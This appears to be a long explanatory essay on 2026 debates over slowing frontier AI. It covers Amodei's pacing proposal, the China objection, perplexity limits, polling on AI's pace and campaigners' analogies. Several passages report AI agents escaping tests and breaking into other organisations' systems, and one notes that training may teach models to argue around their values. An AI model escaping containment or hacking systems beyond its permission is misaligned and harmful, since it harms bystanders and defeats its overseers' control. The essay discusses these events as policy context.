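But safety researchers may also need better models to make progress. Pachocki observed that advances in alignment and monitoring had been closely tied to general advances in AI. In a hypothetical case, AI developed at full speed becomes dangerous in 12 months, but the safety work needed to control it takes 18. If companies halve their rate of progress, the danger arrives after 24 months. The safety work would be finished six months before then if it kept its original pace, but a year too late if it also slowed by half.

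| How far safety work depends on newer models | Safety work finished after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18 months | Ready 6 months early |
| Half | 24 months | Ready just in time |
| Entirely | 36 months | 12 months late |

In the last row, the slowdown doubles the original six-month shortfall. Amodei's case is therefore strongest for work researchers can do with existing models, such as testing how they behave or securing the computers they run on, and weakest for Pachocki's hope that AI will automate much of alignment research.

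### Who supported a slowdown, and who wanted something else

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had conditionally backed a pause in January, supported it. Altman had said in July that companies might have to pace development to leave "enough time for society to harden" against new abilities. Musk's support is harder to reconcile with his company's record. When thezvi reviewed the names on the July petition, he found that xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, was the only leading laboratory conspicuously missing.

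Each man risked little by making these statements, because he was supporting something that would bind his rivals too. But public support from several leaders may make an agreement more likely, just as talk of a race can encourage a race.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a full pause. Amodei (2026) argued against one in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. Someone who already doesn't believe that, as Coxon seems not to, has little reason to prefer pacing to a pause.

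In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future is inevitable. But he did not think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the man whose company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. Anthropic was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

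A slowdown could benefit the leading company. If every company improves at half speed, the leader stays ahead for longer, and requiring new entrants to satisfy expensive evaluators protects it further. But Anthropic was leading partly because it improved its models quickly, so a slowdown would also take away its main advantage. Amodei also asked governments to impose his first step on everyone, which is not quite self-regulation. Karpf's objection is most persuasive about the details, such as who picks the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can publish what they find.

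Washington took a gentler approach with a voluntary White House accord in late September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Would China use the time to catch up?

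President Trump responded to talk of slowing down by saying that America has to stay ahead of China. Many people in American laboratories and government share the worry about falling behind. Axios also mentions an obstacle at home. It says about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so even people who have never used a chatbot could lose money in a slowdown.

The China objection is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' progress, so they can delay their next advances by about six months in total before they fall behind. The real lead over the best open Chinese models was only some months, while Amodei wanted an extra year or two.

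Amodei's plan has two ways to close that gap. One is to lengthen the lead by keeping American controls on exports to China. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models for this, they would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did. The other way is an agreement with China, his third step. Export controls might make that agreement harder to reach, because China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States tried to hold it back, but they might also give the United States something to bargain with.

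The objection is weaker against preparing for an agreement, which is all the petition asked for. If the danger is that nobody can control a very capable AI, a country gains little by building one first. Officials in Beijing and Washington who believe this have a selfish reason to negotiate. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments would need some way to tell each other about accidents before they could trust each other on anything larger, such as a limit on training.

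### From products to laboratories

In early 2023, most complaints were about AI products, and even the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause in training was largely meant to prevent the next product. By 2026, people were also complaining about systems that no customer had ever used. In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer said in *STATEMENT* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped and hacked real organisations on their own, and that the country needed mandatory rules. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

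One of the four claims in the original complaint, that OpenAI gave too many people access, no longer applies because OpenAI kept the research prototype to itself. The other three have become harder to rebut. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Outsiders can't stop an experiment they don't know about. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, whereas ChatGPT users at least choose to open the app.

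The remedies also have to change, because staged release and waiting lists don't prevent an agent from escaping during a test. Preventing that requires secure test environments, monitoring of models inside the company, and independent observers, which is why Amodei's first step is about access to companies.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. These companies need skilled people and a reputation for responsibility, and employees who worry about safety provide both.

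Amodei's November essay contains the main argument for staying. He thinks a careful company can raise the others' standards. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, rivals almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

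This mechanism depends on people being willing to refuse a job. If safety-minded researchers would work at a leading laboratory whatever it did, it would have no reason to change to suit them. So the researchers who stay may get their influence from others leaving or credibly threatening to leave.

Staying also has practical value. Researchers inside OpenAI raised the concerns that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and an outsider could not have done so in time. If many researchers followed Bengio's advice and left, they might help, mainly by slowing the companies or persuading governments to act, but if only a few left, they would mainly leave decisions to colleagues who worry less. A researcher deciding alone cannot know how many others will leave.

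### Did anything slow down by December?

The release dates show no slowdown. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new leading models in October or November, and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had a successor within weeks.

However, releases are a poor measure of progress inside a laboratory. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, what was once a year's improvement takes seven to eight weeks. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

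The analysis supports Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up. It is weaker evidence of whether his essay had any effect, because the period began months before September and the figures come from one company. OpenAI might also have moved even faster without the summer's alarm. It did pause training after the July break-in, but the pause is not visible in METR's overall result.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Congress had not passed any of the bills before it.

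On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the plan, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

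Pachocki suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The laboratories might agree, for example, that none of them may go below 3 on a certain text without an approved safety case. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number that developers already measure and that tends to improve as models become more capable.

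Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward). That can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its ability to predict text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

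Pachocki's essay gives another reason to take this objection seriously. He thinks training on very hard tasks can teach a model to argue its way around its values, and a limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more of this training.

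## What the public thinks of the pace, and how campaigners speak to it

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults about AI from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

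Other pollsters had found similar majorities earlier in the year. The Pew Research Center interviewed people in February, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June. YouGov asked about the pace twice for The Economist in the late spring, and *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (YouGov, 2026) describes the first poll. In January, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about how fast the *use* of AI was moving. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the exact percentages.

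| Pollster, dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI | 59% | 33% | 6% | Draeger |
| Pew, 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May, adults | Development of AI | 71% | 27% | 2% | YouGov |
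| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June, adults | Advance of AI | 65% | 22% | 1% | YouGov |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Development of AI | 64% | 27% | 8% | Fortune |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions differ. YouGov's two results are six points apart, although the polls took place within about three weeks. The first poll's answers add up to 100% and the second's to 88%, so the second probably let people say they weren't sure. Excluding people without an opinion raises the second poll's 65% to 74%, and Pew's 63% to 75%. Without a "not sure" option, people with no firm view may settle for "about right".

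The gap between the parties was nine points in YouGov's first poll, five in its second and 22 in AP-NORC's. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have swayed some Republicans, but the change of pollster could also explain part of the difference. The polls also differ on age. YouGov found people over 65 the most likely to call the pace too fast, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

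### Changes since 2023

Only questions repeated with the same wording can show whether opinion has changed. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated several questions after a year, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a series going back to 2023, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys four months apart. None of these repeated questions is about pace.

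| Opinion | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University |
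| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| I oppose new data centres in my area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Quinnipiac's figures look like a steep souring, but the share expecting more good than harm fell only four points, from 38% to 34%. Most of the rise in "more harm" matches a fall in the number of people with no opinion. Gallup's longer series shows a dip and a return, with opinion in 2026 almost exactly where it was in 2023. (Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good, which about half do, so its percentages can't be set beside Quinnipiac's.)

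Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys. The change on regulation is small enough to be chance, but the change on data centres is not. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos and the American government had Fable 5 switched off, but neither event visibly shifted opinion on regulation. The second survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so it can't show how people reacted to that.

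### What "too fast" covers

None of the five questions in the first table is about whether companies release models too early. Respondents might have taken "development" to mean training new models, introducing them in offices and schools, or building data centres nearby. Fox's question about use comes closest to release, and it produced the smallest majority of the five. The polls are good evidence of unease about AI, but we can infer little from them about what people think OpenAI should have done with ChatGPT in 2022.

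Much of the unease is about jobs. In YouGov's first May poll, 74% of those very worried about losing work their families depend on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those not worried at all. People also worry about electricity. In a Politico poll that Draeger describes, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

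About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. YouGov asked about Yudkowsky's view that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. Most Americans evidently want human control without expecting extinction. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 10,000 people, found that the main reasons Americans give in their own words for calling AI unsafe are that it gets facts wrong, that bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough.

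One person can hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. Amodei's embedded evaluators might help with the second fear, but they could at most postpone the loss of his job.

### What people would give up

People tend to agree with a proposal when the poll question mentions no drawback, so polls that mention one are more useful. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. The question mentions a drawback of going slowly, but its wording also implies that slow work comes out right, which is much of what the two sides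 dispute.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that Fox News gave 1,001 registered voters a harder choice that December. Eight in ten chose a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The margin is striking given how much American politicians talk about China, though both options were abstract.

Support can fall quickly when people would have to give something up themselves. In the Politico poll, 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area, but this fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and 12% if it added $50. That question was about going ahead, but I'd expect support for waiting to fall in a similar way if a pollster asked people to accept, say, two more years without a treatment for their own illness.

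Campaign groups' polls should be read with particular care. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in which just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nobody yet knows how to prove that, so the pause could last indefinitely, which some supporters may not have realised. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. The two results may reflect much the same opinion, since a pause "until safety is proven" sounds much milder than a stop.

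### Does the issue move votes?

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, has collected polls for campaigners to use. In one, from January 2024, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of voters in a Fox poll from May called federal regulation of AI extremely or very urgent.

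These questions cover only AI, and a voter who finds AI urgent may find rent and healthcare more urgent. To measure how much AI affects votes, a pollster would have to ask voters to weigh it against other issues.

Worried voters also lack an obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports responses to a question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. Either party could still win these voters over, but neither has yet lost much support by ignoring them.

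### Experts and the public

In 2024, Pew asked similar questions of the American public and about 1,000 AI experts. The comparison roughly tests a suggestion companies sometimes make, that people fear AI because they don't understand it. The experts were far more hopeful than the public. 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But majorities of both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

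So people who know more about AI tend to expect more benefit from it, but they are no more likely to trust the government to do enough. Many of the experts earn their living from AI, which may partly explain their optimism.

### Warmer opinion abroad

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries. In the United States, 38% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 44% in Western Europe, 55% on average, 70% in Malaysia and 85% in China (Malay Mail, 2026).

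Opinion has also become more positive in some European countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares responses to this Ipsos question in 2022 and 2025, and finds increases of 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

People can be excited about AI and still worry about it. In India 79% of people were excited about AI and 63% were nervous, according to Ipsos (2026), so at least 42% were both. In China 79% said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. None of these questions is about pace, and someone who sees more benefits than drawbacks may still think the products were released too early.

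Ipsos also surveys people online, which in poorer countries leaves out many who are older, rural or less educated. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used telephone and face-to-face interviews outside the United States and still found large differences between countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

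### Using a product and objecting to it

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues' figures imply that at least 12% of adults both use chatbots and think AI is advancing too quickly, and the actual share is probably much larger. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

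Using a chatbot shows only that people find it worth their time now that it exists, although defenders of early release can cite the number of users as a sign of public support. Pew found that more people said chatbots made them more productive than less productive (30% to 5%), but more also expected AI to harm society than to help it (40% to 16%). These views are compatible, since a person can benefit from chatbots and still want limits on AI.

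People sometimes use a product mainly because others do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a case of this in 2023, when they offered American students money to quit TikTok for four weeks. The students wanted about $59 on average to quit by themselves, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university quit, including themselves. Something similar may be true of a copywriter who uses ChatGPT because her competitors do. She would lose work if only she gave it up, yet she might have preferred it to come out five years later.

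People who use AI more seem to have a better opinion of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users split evenly on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, while people who hadn't used it in the past month expected harm by 54% to 9%. That may be because people who like AI use it more. Even among heavy users, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

People's comfort with AI also depends on its use. CBS News (2026) found that Americans were comfortable with AI that proofreads or searches, but not with AI that diagnoses illness, does their taxes or drives. People who object to early release may therefore object to some of the jobs that companies and employers have given AI, and not to the chatbot itself.

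### Guinea pigs, drugs, bombs and social media

Campaigners usually make the complaint by comparison, and the choice of comparison matters because each one suggests a different remedy.

People who say companies use the public as guinea pigs are complaining about consent. The complaint applies best to bystanders, such as the companies whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into. The analogy is too flattering to developers in one respect, because scientists normally keep a comparison group and OpenAI had none when it gave GPT-4o to everyone.

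Comparing AI to untested drugs implies that it should go through trials and be licensed. The comparison works fairly well for a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night, since the user is the one at risk, but less so for Mythos, which could harm people who have never used it. A trial with willing volunteers would reveal little about that harm. A medicine also keeps the same formula after approval, while an AI model can change after release. OpenAI produced the flattering version of GPT-4o by updating a model it had already released, so licensing the original would not have protected users.

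People who want treaties and inspections for AI compare it to nuclear weapons. Both involve rival governments, extreme danger and difficulty trusting an opponent. But bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make in secret, while anyone can copy a model's weights, and AI, unlike a bomb, has everyday uses such as helping with homework. Physicists also had a theory that let them calculate, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they concluded that it could not. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies in 2025 to make a similar calculation of the risk of losing control of AI, but they have no comparable theory to base it on.

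Social media is the comparison most people can check against their own lives. Axios suggested that the public may have learned from smartphones and social networks that early mistakes are almost impossible to correct once everyone depends on a platform. Several of the companies behind those products also develop AI. But after some 20 years, researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed teenagers. A few more months of testing would have revealed little about these effects, as with attachment to GPT-4o, so the comparison supports a gradual release better than a short delay.

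### From "The AI Dilemma" to the hunger strikes

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used several of these comparisons in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, was already known for criticising social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. They wanted companies to slow public releases and to presume new models unsafe until shown otherwise. These demands were closer to the complaint about early release than those of the pause letter two weeks later.

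Harris and Raskin opened the talk by asking the audience whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it thought there was at least a 10% chance that everyone would die. They took the numbers from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which only 162 people had answered the relevant question. The statistic held up reasonably well in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, where between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The aeroplane analogy is weaker, since AI researchers have no accident record to draw on.

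The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that Altman and Hassabis signed in May 2023. It listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Amodei also signed it, and the signatories' reputations made the subject respectable.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The early signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The demand for public buy-in is unusual because it would require the public's consent even if scientists were satisfied. The institute did not specify how to measure that consent. An opinion poll would be a poor way to do it, because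 the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Protesters have sometimes been more specific. In June 2025 the group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published safety information only weeks later. That September Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a shorter one outside DeepMind. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to commit to halting releases of frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum, Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause, though he may well have held this view already.

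These protests were tiny, usually dozens of people, while the polls imply that well over 100 million American adults think AI is moving too fast. Most of them don't feel strongly enough about AI in general to protest. Opposition to data centres is stronger. In Annenberg's summer survey, 44% of people *strongly* opposed having one in their area. Someone who wants to slow AI down may find more allies at a planning meeting than outside an AI laboratory, though most will be there because of noise and electricity bills.

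### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Gebru and her colleagues argued that the pause letter distracted people from harm already under way. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in a paper published in 2025. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated how much various risks worried them.

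The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. This is consistent with the AP-NORC poll, in which people gave protecting workers and keeping AI under human control about the same priority.

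This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed supply of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper has only one front page, and a senator's office may have one person working on AI, so a hearing on extinction can displace a hearing on deepfakes even if voters care about deepfakes as much as before. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect.

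### Does alarm advertise the product?

The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. On this view, someone who warns that a chatbot may end civilisation is helping to sell it, because investors hear that the technology is enormously powerful and customers may conclude that it can handle routine work such as invoicing.

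If warnings about AI serve as advertising, they haven't made the public like it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% an unfavourable one. In a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), 78% thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, though 71% also thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. Investors, however, have kept funding AI throughout the warnings, though they might have done so anyway because of the revenue.

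The charge also fits some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Reichstadter had nothing to sell. Chief executives' warnings are easier to judge alongside what they ask for, an approach similar to the idea of costly signals that Toner and her co-authors proposed. The heads of the laboratories gave up nothing by signing the 2023 statement. Amodei later asked for a law that could block his own company's models, which would burden the company if Congress passed it, although it might burden smaller competitors more.
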